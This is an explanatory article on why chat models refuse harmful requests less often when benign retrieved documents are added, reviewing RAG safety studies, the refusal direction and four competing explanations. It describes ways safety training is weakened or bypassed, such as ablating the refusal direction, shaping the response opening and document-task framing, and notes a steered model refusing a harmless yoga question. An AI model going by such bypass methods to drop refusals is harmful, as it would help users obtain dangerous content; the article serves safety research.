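# Why language models refuse less when harmless documents are added to the prompt

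## Refusal, added documents and the four explanations

Developers train the language models in chat assistants to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. A refusal is a response that declines a request because it is harmful, and a model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Safety tests mostly give the model the harmful question by itself, but in everyday use the question often comes with other text, such as search results, company manuals or encyclopaedia pages. Many models then answer questions that they otherwise refuse, even when the added text is benign context, which is harmless in itself and does not contain the harmful answer. The refusal loss is the fall in a model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests after something is added to the prompt.

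An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) drew attention to the problem in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. When they gave eleven models harmful questions together with paragraphs from Wikipedia, the share of harmful responses from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. There are four competing explanations, and each would require a different fix. The cause could be the opening words of the response, the way attention spreads over a longer prompt, the short prompts that developers used for safety training, or the instruction to answer from documents.

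### How documents enter the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a set-up that searches a document collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. In the notation of An and colleagues, a search component takes the user's question $q$ and returns the $k$ best-matching documents $D_k$. The language model $G$ then produces the response

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q),$$

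where $i$ is an instruction and $\oplus$ stands for the template that joins the pieces in order. Without retrieval the response is $r = G(i' \oplus q)$, with a different instruction $i'$.

The documents came from English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each. A keyword-matching method called BM25 retrieved five passages per question, so prompts in the RAG condition had about 5,000 characters or more of encyclopaedia text before the question. The model was instructed to answer only from the documents in the RAG condition, and only from its own knowledge in the comparison condition.

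A RAG prompt has a different instruction from a bare-question prompt, is many times longer, and puts the question after the documents. An and colleagues kept the wording of the two instructions as close as they could, but the model had to be told to use the documents in one case and its memory in the other. A lower refusal rate in the RAG condition is therefore not enough to determine which of these differences caused it.

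Software then wraps the whole prompt in the model's chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The model receives one sequence, in which only wording and markers separate the instruction, the documents and the question.

### From prompt to response

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update of token $i$ at layer $l$ in two steps:

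$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP step, a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

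Attention runs in parallel units called heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on. The weights add up to one, and the head collects information from each token in proportion to its weight. The attention share of a span of text, here the harmful request, is the fraction of a head's weight that falls on that span.

The order of the prompt matters because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the documents come before the question, the question's vectors can include information from the documents, but the documents' vectors contain nothing about the question. If the question comes first, its vectors are the same as they would be without the documents, and the documents' vectors can include information from the question. In either order, the last tokens of the prompt can draw on everything before them.

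The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the computation runs again. Each token of the response therefore becomes input for the tokens after it. If a response begins with "I cannot", the model computes the probabilities for every later token from a sequence that includes those words.

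Refusal appears to form largely at the template markers, the last tokens before the response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with the markers that follow the request and 58.9% without them. In a RAG prompt, the computation at those positions has to pick out a harmful request of a sentence or two from several pages of harmless text.

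### How developers train refusal

Training for refusal usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write example responses, including refusals of harmful requests, and training adjusts the model so that those responses become more probable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, for a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, as

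$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $y_t$ given the prompt and the response so far. The formula rewards a refusal only on the prompts $x$ that the developer put into the training set. What the model does on a very different $x$ depends on how far the lesson carries over.

The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the scoring model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Developers combine these methods differently. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) list supervised fine-tuning with DPO for Qwen2.5, supervised fine-tuning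 with RLHF for Gemma 3, and DPO with rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled responses) for Llama 3.2. All the models they tested refused less often with retrieval, so a single training method is unlikely to be the cause.

### What counts as a refusal

The easiest way to measure refusal is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The method works because refusals are formulaic. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to a set of 330 harmful instructions. But phrase matching gives no information about the rest of the response, so Arditi and colleagues also used a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The unsafe response rate is the share of responses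 to harmful requests that such a model labels unsafe.

Adding documents makes both measures harder to interpret, because it gives a model a new reason to decline. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked Microsoft's Phi-4 a question about a violent crime described in a book. Without documents, the model declined, calling the subject inappropriate and unsafe. With randomly chosen documents about gardening in the prompt, it apologised and said the documents contained nothing on the subject. The second response is an inability answer, meaning that the model declines because the documents lack the information, not because the request is harmful. Because the response opens with "I'm sorry", a typical phrase list would still count it as a refusal.

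Another class of response is safe compliance, in which the model neither refuses nor provides anything harmful. For example, when asked how to intercept network traffic, Phi-4 warned that this was illegal and then explained how to protect a network against it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort responses into these classes, and its labels matched human annotators' labels in 85% of cases.

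The unsafe response rate and the refusal rate therefore do not add up to 100%. Google's Gemma-7B is the clearest example. In tests by An and colleagues, it seemed unaffected by retrieval, giving few unsafe responses with or without it, but this was in large part because it read the documents poorly. When they asked the models harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Gemma-7B declined 22.2% of them, usually claiming mistakenly that the documents held nothing relevant. No other model declined more than 4.7%.

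Judges also disagree with one another. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three guard models over the same responses and computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. On questions about financial crime, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of responses and WildGuard flagged 23.0%. But the trends across conditions were much the same under each judge, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons of rates between studies.

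### The refusal direction

Phrase lists and judges apply only once a response exists. To see whether a refusal is forming before that, researchers look at the residual stream. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average internal vectors for prompts it refuses and for prompts it answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer $l$ and each template position $i$ after the instruction they computed

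$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

and then kept the one vector that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. Strictly, this compares harmful with harmless prompts, which amounts to the same thing only as long as the model refuses nearly all of the harmful ones. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sorted prompts by whether the model had in fact refused them, which fits the definition more closely.

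Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on thirteen open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the component along this direction from every vector in the model, the models refused less often and produced harmful responses. When they added the direction to the vectors for 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too, with one declining to list the health benefits of yoga and saying that yoga could be dangerous.

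That work dates from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Later findings are more complicated. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that a cone of directions can control refusal, so the single vector is one of many. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal.

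The most relevant qualification for documents comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). They computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of requests too incomplete to answer. Many of the directions were far apart, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Adding any one of them raised refusal generally, in much the same way, but removing them had more selective effects. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues did not test inability answers about missing documents. If those behave like the most similar categories in the study,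 a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still giving inability answers.

The direction is still useful for measurement. A researcher can give a model the same harmful request with and without documents and compare how far the vector before the response points along the direction. But the direction usually comes from short prompts, so a weak reading on a long prompt may mean either that no refusal formed or that the model represents refusal somewhat differently on long prompts.

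### Four explanations

According to the first-token explanation, refusal depends on the opening tokens of the response, so anything that changes the opening removes the refusal. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves those of later tokens close to what they would be in a model without such training. Added documents would then reduce refusals by making another opening more likely, such as "Based on the provided documents".

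According to the dilution explanation, added text takes attention away from the harmful request because attention weights add up to one. This weakens the signal that triggers refusal. Suppose a head weights each token of the request 150 times as heavily as a token of the documents. A 20-token request then gets 75% of the head's attention when the documents total 1,000 tokens, and 23% when they total 10,000. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this explanation, though for guard models, not chat models.

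Other researchers attribute the drop in refusals to the safety training itself, which is the training-distribution explanation. They argue that developers trained models to refuse harmful requests that were short and had no documents attached, and that what the models learned does not carry over to long prompts full of documents. *LongSafety* (2024), a dataset of long prompts for safety training, is based on this explanation.

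According to the task-framing explanation, models refuse less because an instruction to extract, summarise or answer sets a task that does not trigger refusal, regardless of the documents' content or length. Epifantsev and colleagues offer evidence from a related case, in which an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter kept refusal from forming.

Five changes to the prompt or the response help distinguish the four explanations. The expectations below follow from the simplest form of each explanation, and its proponents have not always stated them.

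| Change | First-token | Dilution | Training-distribution | Task-framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document against ten | No difference unless the extra documents change the opening | Greater refusal loss with ten | Greater loss with ten, though one document already departs from training | Little difference, since the instruction is the same |
| On-topic against unrelated documents of equal length | Greater loss with the documents that make an answering opening likelier | Little difference, unless on-topic text draws more attention | Little difference, if length is the mismatch | Fewer refusals with both; answers with on-topic documents, inability answers with unrelated ones |
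| Same documents, different instruction | Loss follows the opening that the instruction calls for | No difference | Little difference, if length is the mismatch | Large difference |
| Documents before or after the request | No difference unless the order changes the opening | Greater loss with documents after the request, if heads favour nearby text | Greater loss with documents after the request, since bare training prompts end with it | No difference |
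| Same forced opening, with and without documents | Documents make little further difference | Documents still lower refusal | Documents still lower refusal | Documents and instruction still lower refusal |

If a researcher forces the response to begin with a refusal phrase and the model then refuses despite the documents, that result barely supports the first-token explanation, because Qi and colleagues found that even models without safety training mostly continue safely from such a phrase. It is more informative to force the same opening with and without the documents and check whether the documents still affect refusal.

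Comparisons with unrelated documents can mislead in a different way. On the task-framing explanation, a model that follows the instruction and finds nothing relevant will give an inability answer, which lowers both the refusal rate and the unsafe response rate. Researchers who report only the unsafe response rate would find that unrelated documents make the model safer, and might count this as evidence against task framing even though task framing predicts it.

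### Which explanations compete

The first-token explanation is compatible with each of the others. It concerns where in the response refusal is fragile, and leaves open why documents change the opening. Diluted attention, an unfamiliar prompt or an instruction to summarise could each cause that change. The first-token explanation competes with the others only in its strong form, which is that documents affect refusal only through the opening.

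Dilution and the training-distribution explanation can also both be true. Attention heads may attend too little to the request in long prompts because safety training never included such prompts. The two explanations imply different fixes. If dilution is the immediate cause, raising the request's share of attention should restore refusal without new training. If the training data are the cause, safety training on long prompts should restore it even where that share stays low. The explanations also differ on the effect of a single short document, which barely dilutes the request but already makes the prompt unlike a bare question.

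The main disagreement is between task framing and the explanations based on length. Under dilution, changing the instruction should not have a large effect on refusal if the documents stay the same, whereas under task framing, changing the length should have little effect if the instruction stays the same. Both effects may exist, in which case the question is how much each contributes to the drop in refusals.

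The training-distribution explanation competes with task framing if the training prompts were short, but if they lacked document tasks, it explains why such a task fails to trigger refusal, and the two explanations merge. An and colleagues lean towards the merged version. They suspect, but did not test, that an instruction to synthesise source documents does not match the safety training, and that the model, having bypassed that training, draws on its own knowledge to be as helpful as it can.

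## Eleven models answering harmful questions with Wikipedia paragraphs

In April 2025, An and colleagues at Bloomberg published a comparison of eleven models, which led to the suspicion that document tasks bypass safety training. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions. Most of the models gave many more unsafe responses when Wikipedia paragraphs came with the question, although few of the paragraphs contained anything harmful. Several of the team's comparisons are relevant to the four explanations, although the team did not set out to choose between them.

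### Questions, settings and judges

The questions came from two public test collections, the Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark and HarmBench, which together cover nine datasets. Each question falls into one of 16 risk categories based on OpenAI's policy. Some categories, such as malware, are plainly dangerous, while others, such as political campaigning and tailored financial advice, are closer to things a company may not want its chatbot to do. An and colleagues assumed that a model should answer none of the questions, with or without documents. They asked each one without trying to trick the model.

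The experiment had a third setting in addition to the bare question and the documents-only prompt with five paragraphs. In this setting, the model could use both the same paragraphs and its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, then labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

Wikipedia contains some harmful material, so the team labelled the documents too. Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on responses, which makes it less reliable on documents, so they added Llama-3-70B as a second judge and counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both judges agreed. A set of five paragraphs counted as unsafe if at least one of them was, and 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Most of these concerned malware, since an encyclopaedia's account of famous malware can help to answer a request for new malware.

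### Which models changed

Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses with documents. The table shows five of these, followed by the three models whose rates barely changed. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted 94.7% and 5.3%. For Llama-3-8B this gives 9.2%, matching the figure An and colleagues report.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document | All questions with documents (computed) |
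|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Three models had an unsafe response rate of 0.3% on the questions alone. With documents, their rates were 1.0%, 8.8% and 9.2%, so a test without documents would have missed a ninefold difference. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same when documents were added, with the Mistral models and Zephyr last both times. An and colleagues conclude from this that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them, but the ranking without documents is a poor guide among the top models. Llama-2-7B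 fell from first to fourth when documents were added.

These figures are rates of unsafe output. The team did not directly measure how far refusal rates fell, but the figures give a rough minimum for the Llama models. Those models refused nearly all the questions when no documents were present, so most of the unsafe responses added by documents must have replaced refusals. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate therefore probably fell by at least nine percentage points, and it could have fallen by much more. We can't infer a minimum for GPT-4o and the Mistral models in the same way, because some of their safe responses without documents may not have been refusals.

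Relying on one judge also adds uncertainty. Guard models seldom mistake a plain refusal for a harmful response, but a model that answers from documents writes more about drugs, fraud or malware, which gives the judge more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. Judges can also miss harmful responses. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's comparison of guard models, the newer LlamaGuard-3 flagged 14.1% of responses and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. Another judge would probably have changed the percentages in the table, but is unlikely to have eliminated a rise from 0.3% to 9.2%.

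### Safe documents and most of the unsafe responses

An obvious suspicion is that the models copied harmful material from Wikipedia. The figures for Llama-3-8B allow a check. Let $U$ be an unsafe response, $S$ a safe set of documents and $H$ a set with at least one unsafe paragraph. Then

$$P(U) = P(U \mid S)\,P(S) + P(U \mid H)\,P(H) = 0.079 \times 0.947 + 0.315 \times 0.053 \approx 0.075 + 0.017 \approx 0.092.$$

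The model gave about 418 unsafe responses to the roughly 5,296 questions that came with safe documents, and about 93 to the roughly 296 that came with unsafe documents. About 82% of the unsafe responses were therefore to questions with safe documents. Without documents, the model gave about 17 unsafe responses to the whole set of questions.

Cleaning the document collection would therefore not solve the problem. If every unsafe paragraph were removed, and the affected questions then got unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest, Llama-3-8B's unsafe response rate would fall from 9.2% to about 7.9%, still about 26 times the rate without documents.

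The unsafe response rate was four times as high with unsafe documents (31.5%) as with safe ones (7.9%). Safe documents still account for most of the unsafe responses because they were about eighteen times as common. The difference in rates can't be attributed entirely to the documents, because the two groups contain different questions. Malware questions dominated the group with unsafe documents, and malware was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories on questions asked without documents.

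A more serious worry is that some sets labelled safe contain harmful paragraphs, because a rule that requires two judges to agree will miss some. But about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to be mislabelled to explain the 7.9% rate of unsafe responses, assuming that truly safe documents left the rate at 0.3% and mislabelled sets raised it to 31.5%. An error that large seems unlikely, because An and colleagues checked a sample of documents by hand and found that the rule worked well.

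The retriever chose paragraphs based only on the question, so every model received the same ones, but the risk categories that grew worse varied from model to model. This is another reason to doubt that the documents' content explains the rise in unsafe responses. Llama-3-8B was unsafe in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. That is weaker evidence than the differences between models, because its roughly 17 unsafe responses without documents were unlikely to cover all 16 categories, while the roughly 500 with documents easily could.

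### Zephyr, Gemma and Claude

The documents could have raised the rates by giving models facts they lacked, which would make them more able to answer harmful questions. Or they could have weakened the effect of safety training, so that models stopped refusing questions they could already answer.

Zephyr-7B helps separate these because it had little safety training to lose. An and colleagues describe it, somewhat imprecisely, as a version of Mistral with the alignment removed. According to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, the developers removed the built-in alignment from the training datasets because this made the model more helpful, and did not train it for safety in the preference stage.

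Zephyr's unsafe response rate was 38.5% without documents and 36.7% with harmless ones. Harmful documents raised it to 76.9%, so the rate had room to rise, and those documents added something to what Zephyr could or would write. If harmless documents supplied missing ability, they should have raised the rate too. The lack of an increase suggests that in the other models, harmless documents mainly undid refusal.

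Mistral-7B v0.3 fits this reading. With safe documents, its rate rose from 20.5% to 35.0%, close to that of its relative Zephyr. Llama-3-8B stayed far below that level, so it kept much of its tendency to refuse even with five paragraphs in the prompt.

One weakness in the argument from Zephyr is that the documents may have turned some of its harmful answers into inability answers while making other answers harmful, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Counting the inability answers would settle this, but they can't be counted from the unsafe response rate. Zephyr is also only one model, so the inference from it is suggestive at best.

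Gemma-7B barely changed for another reason, which is that it read the documents poorly. An and colleagues showed this with 445 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% of them correctly, while the other ten models scored between 63.6% and 77.8%.

It is uncertain how much poor reading lowered Gemma-7B's unsafe response rate. If poor reading made it decline 22.2% of the harmful questions, the same share as for the harmless ones, correcting for this would raise the rate only from 2.9% to about 3.8%, still far below GPT-4o's. But the documents contained the answers to the harmless questions and not to most of the harmful ones, so Gemma-7B probably said it couldn't answer a larger share of the harmful questions. With unsafe documents, which gave it harmful material to use, its rate rose to 15.9%. Poor reading is a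 good reason not to count Gemma-7B as a safe model, though it may not fully explain the low rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, had an unsafe response rate of only 0.7% with safe documents. Poor reading cannot explain this, because the model also had the highest score on the harmless questions, 77.8%. Putting five paragraphs in front of a question therefore does not always cause a large rise in unsafe responses. This counts against a version of the dilution explanation in which only the length of the text matters, since the same paragraphs compete with the question for attention in every model. Claude's attention heads may favour the request more strongly, or its safety training may have included documents. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out others.

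### One paragraph and several

An and colleagues varied the number of retrieved paragraphs, nearly all of them safe, and found that even one changed the models' behaviour significantly. Adding more tended to raise the unsafe response rate further.

Adding a single paragraph also changes the instruction, so either the text or the new instruction could cause the effect. Adding more paragraphs lengthens the text but doesn't change the instruction.

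Dilution does not easily explain the effect of a single paragraph. A 1,000-character paragraph is roughly 250 tokens. In the earlier illustration of a head that favours a 20-token request 150 to 1, the request would keep about 92% of the head's attention with one paragraph and about 71% with five. The request would lose more attention in a head that favours it less, but on figures like these, dilution would predict a small effect at first and a larger one later. The training-distribution explanation can account for both findings, whereas task framing predicts only the jump with the first paragraph.

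The further rise may be compatible with task framing, though it looks like evidence against it. Each extra paragraph makes it more likely that the prompt contains something the model can use. A model that stops refusing after one paragraph might give an inability answer if that paragraph doesn't help, and a harmful answer if a later one does. The unsafe response rate would then climb with the number of paragraphs even if the refusal rate did not change after the first. A researcher could separate the effect of length from that of usefulness by keeping one relevant paragraph and padding the prompt with unrelated text. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of safety in search agents mainly to the presence of retrieved text rather than its amount.

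### Harmless facts and the model's own knowledge

Safe documents contain no harmful answers, so the harmful content in the responses must have come from somewhere else. An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents and described two patterns.

In some cases, the document was harmless but relevant to the question, and the model used facts from it in a harmful answer. One document described how police use GPS trackers to monitor vehicles, and the model turned it into advice on evading pursuit. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial.

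In other cases the model added harmful information that was not in the documents, although it had been told to use only the documents. The information must have come from the model's training, yet the model had not given it when asked the question alone. An and colleagues say that this happened frequently and that harmful reuse of facts from the documents happened occasionally. The frequent pattern is more informative about the four explanations because the documents supplied none of the harmful content, so the model must already have been able to produce it. This supports the same conclusion as Zephyr's flat rate. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) later found the same with newer models and fixed web pages, including pages that argued against the harmful act.

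The unsafe response rates were nearly the same whether or not the instruction allowed the models to use their own knowledge, which fits this pattern. The rise in the main comparison therefore can't be attributed to the documents-only prompt forbidding the models to use their memory. The result is still consistent with task framing, because both instructions asked the model to answer with the help of documents.

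A further test suggests that Llama-3-8B, at least, did not simply ignore the restriction. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions with five randomly chosen paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% correctly, compared with 65.2% when the paragraphs held the answer. Evidently, it almost never answered from memory when the documents were unrelated to the question. Other models followed the restriction less closely, and Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly with random paragraphs.

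Llama-3-8B mostly obeyed the restriction when given harmless questions with unrelated documents, but broke it in at least some cases when given harmful questions with matching documents. The relevance of the documents may explain the difference. However, the two tests also used different questions, and only a comparison that kept the same harmful questions throughout could establish this explanation, as in the later tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser.

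### What the team suspected

An and colleagues suspect that models refuse less when given documents because they prioritize helpfulness over safety, but say that future work must identify the mechanisms. Their explanation has several parts, and some could be true even if others are false.

One possible reason is that relevant documents make a topic appear safe to the model. An encyclopaedia article about explosives might make a question about explosives look like ordinary research. If this is right, the model's internal representation of the request as harmful should weaken when documents are present. The team measured only responses, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against this.

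Another part of the explanation is a suspected mismatch between document tasks and safety training. If so, a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, because its training to refuse harmful requests did not cover such tasks. A direct test would keep the documents and change the instruction, for example by asking the model to ignore the documents or to judge whether the question is appropriate. The three settings do not include this test.

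The last part, that a model that does not refuse draws on its own knowledge, has the best support, because the hand-read responses contain harmful information that was absent from the documents. But it describes what happens after refusal has failed, so it is compatible with all four explanations of the failure, including the first-token explanation. The experiment provides no direct evidence for or against that explanation, because the team did not control how the responses began.

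The team's tests of adversarial prompts, which are optimised to defeat refusal, offer some indirect support for the mismatch idea. Prompts that worked on bare questions failed once documents were added, and optimising them with the documents in place helped. Like safety training, these attacks transferred poorly from bare questions to prompts with documents. The parallel is loose, because an optimised prompt may depend on the exact text around it in a way that trained refusal does not.

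## Documents that hold the answer, share the topic or are unrelated

In the Bloomberg experiment, a search component chose the Wikipedia paragraphs, so harmful and safe paragraphs came with different questions. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser of the University of Ottawa published a test that avoids this problem. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that do not contain it, and with unrelated articles.

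The models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the prompt. On-topic documents left most of the models about as safe as they were without documents, and unrelated documents made all five safer. The last two results seem to contradict the finding that harmless documents weaken refusal, but they are hard to interpret because the prompts told the models to answer only from the documents.

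### Why the documents were fixed in advance

The safety of a RAG system depends on its search component as well as its model. If the search misses a harmful article, the system looks safe for a reason unrelated to refusal. The retrieved documents also depend on the question, so An and colleagues could not separate the effect of harmful paragraphs from that of the questions used to retrieve them.

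RAG-Safety-Bench attaches documents to each question beforehand. Every model receives the same documents, and every question appears in all four conditions. Differences between conditions therefore can't come from search quality or a different mix of questions.

For each of 20 kinds of harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser picked Wikipedia articles likely to contain usable harmful information. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote questions that could be answered from those articles, with a short summary of each expected answer. Of the 987 questions, 304 were about explosives, so the test used a balanced subset with at most 20 questions of each kind. GPT-4.1-mini checked the documents, and a question was kept only if its source article contained a full answer (200 questions) or a partial one (146) and the on-topic articles contained none of the answer.

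The conditions still differ in more than relevance. The answer-present condition has one article, while the on-topic and random conditions usually have three, each cut off at 12,000 characters. The models were also instructed to answer only from their own knowledge when they had no documents, and only from the documents in the other three conditions. A comparison with the no-document condition therefore changes both the text and the instruction, as in An and colleagues' experiment. Comparisons among the three document conditions are cleaner because the instruction stays the same.

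### How often the models gave the correct answer

The study's two main measures, accuracy and judged harm, are distinct. To measure accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with the expected answer. A response counted as accurate if it gave at least one of the specific facts or a workable method, even if it also included warnings. On a sample of 100 responses, Claude's ratings matched those of human annotators in 95% to 96% of cases. The table also shows accuracy on 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, an existing test of how well models use documents.

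| Model | Harmless, answer present | Harmful, answer present | Harmless, no documents | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 74.9% | 5.3% | 25.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 41.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 90.7% | 4.2% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 41.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
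| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 82.9% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models read documents well, so none could look safe just by failing to find the answer, as Gemma-7B may have in the earlier experiment.

Comparing the two answer-present columns gives a rough idea of how much refusal survived. Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.8% of the harmless questions correctly but only 41.3% of the harmful ones, a gap of 46.5 percentage points. For Phi-4 the gap was 50.9 points. Both models could presumably have extracted many more of the harmful answers than they gave. Qwen-2.5 and Ministral-3 answered harmful questions correctly at least as often as harmless ones. A response that gives the answer can't also be a refusal, so apart from scoring errors, Ministral-3 refused at most 9.3% of the harmful questions in this condition and Qwen-2.5 at most 17.1%.

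The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty and scoring, but the gaps for Llama-3.1 and Phi-4 are too large to attribute easily to scoring. If an instruction to answer from documents were enough to prevent refusal in every model, these two should have answered far more of the harmful questions.

Models that answered harmless questions more accurately when the answer was present tended to answer harmful ones less accurately (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. They suggest that larger and more capable models may have better safety training. With only five models, though, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about one time in five.

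The answer-present condition is also easier than ordinary retrieval, because the model receives only one article, which contains the answer. On the harmless questions, accuracy fell to between 20.4% and 33.3% when the prompt included distracting passages and limited the amount of useful text. If a search returned the harmful article among several others, the model would probably give fewer correct harmful answers than the table shows.

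### Answers from memory

In An and colleagues' data, the questions changed along with the documents, so the data don't show whether relevant documents make a model more likely to break an instruction to answer only from the documents. The on-topic and random columns help answer this.

Here the questions are the same in both columns, and according to the audit neither set of documents contains the answers. Correct answers must therefore come mainly from the models' own knowledge, which the instruction told them not to use. All five models gave more correct answers with on-topic documents than with random ones. Out of 346 questions, Ministral-3 went from 3 correct answers with random documents to about 65 with on-topic ones, Qwen-2.5 from 8 to about 60, and Llama-3.1, which gave the fewest, from 1 to about 15.

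Relevant documents thus seem to make a model more likely to use its own knowledge, even when they don't supply the answer. But GPT-4.1-mini may have missed partial answers in some on-topic articles. The on-topic articles may also have been longer than the random ones, which could have made the models follow the instruction less closely.

### How often guard models judged the responses harmful

For the second measure, a response counted as harmful if at least two of three guard models flagged it. Across all models and conditions, 17.4% of the 6,920 responses were harmful by this rule, whereas 24.3% were accurate (averaging the harmful-question columns above). The guard models did not flag some accurate responses that described historical events or nonviolent crimes, although Indira Saravanan and Fraser think they probably should have. In other accurate responses, the model gave the information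 but said it was for educational purposes only.

Every model's harm rate was highest when the documents contained the answer. The largest increases over the no-document condition were mostly in technical subjects, such as explosives, drugs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where a model is less likely to have learned the details in training. Ministral-3 and Qwen-2.5 also gave harmful responses about suicide and self-harm more often. This condition does not measure the effect of benign context, since the documents contain the harmful answer. But refusals are easiest to recognise here, because a claim that the information is missing would be false.

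With on-topic documents, the harm rates of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral-3 returned to roughly their no-document levels or lower. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low. Qwen-2.5 was the exception, with a harm rate well below its answer-present rate but above its no-document rate. It was the third-safest model without documents and the least safe in both the answer-present and on-topic conditions. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the safest two with and without documents, so An and colleagues' conclusion that the safety ranking mostly persists holds for them but not for Qwen-2.5.

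Qwen-2.5's responses to one question about a chemical weapon illustrate the exception. Without documents, the model refused, and with the source article it answered directly. With on-topic articles, it gave a disclaimer that the documents lacked the details, followed by a list of general considerations for carrying out the harmful task. With random articles, it gave only an apology and a statement that the documents were unrelated.

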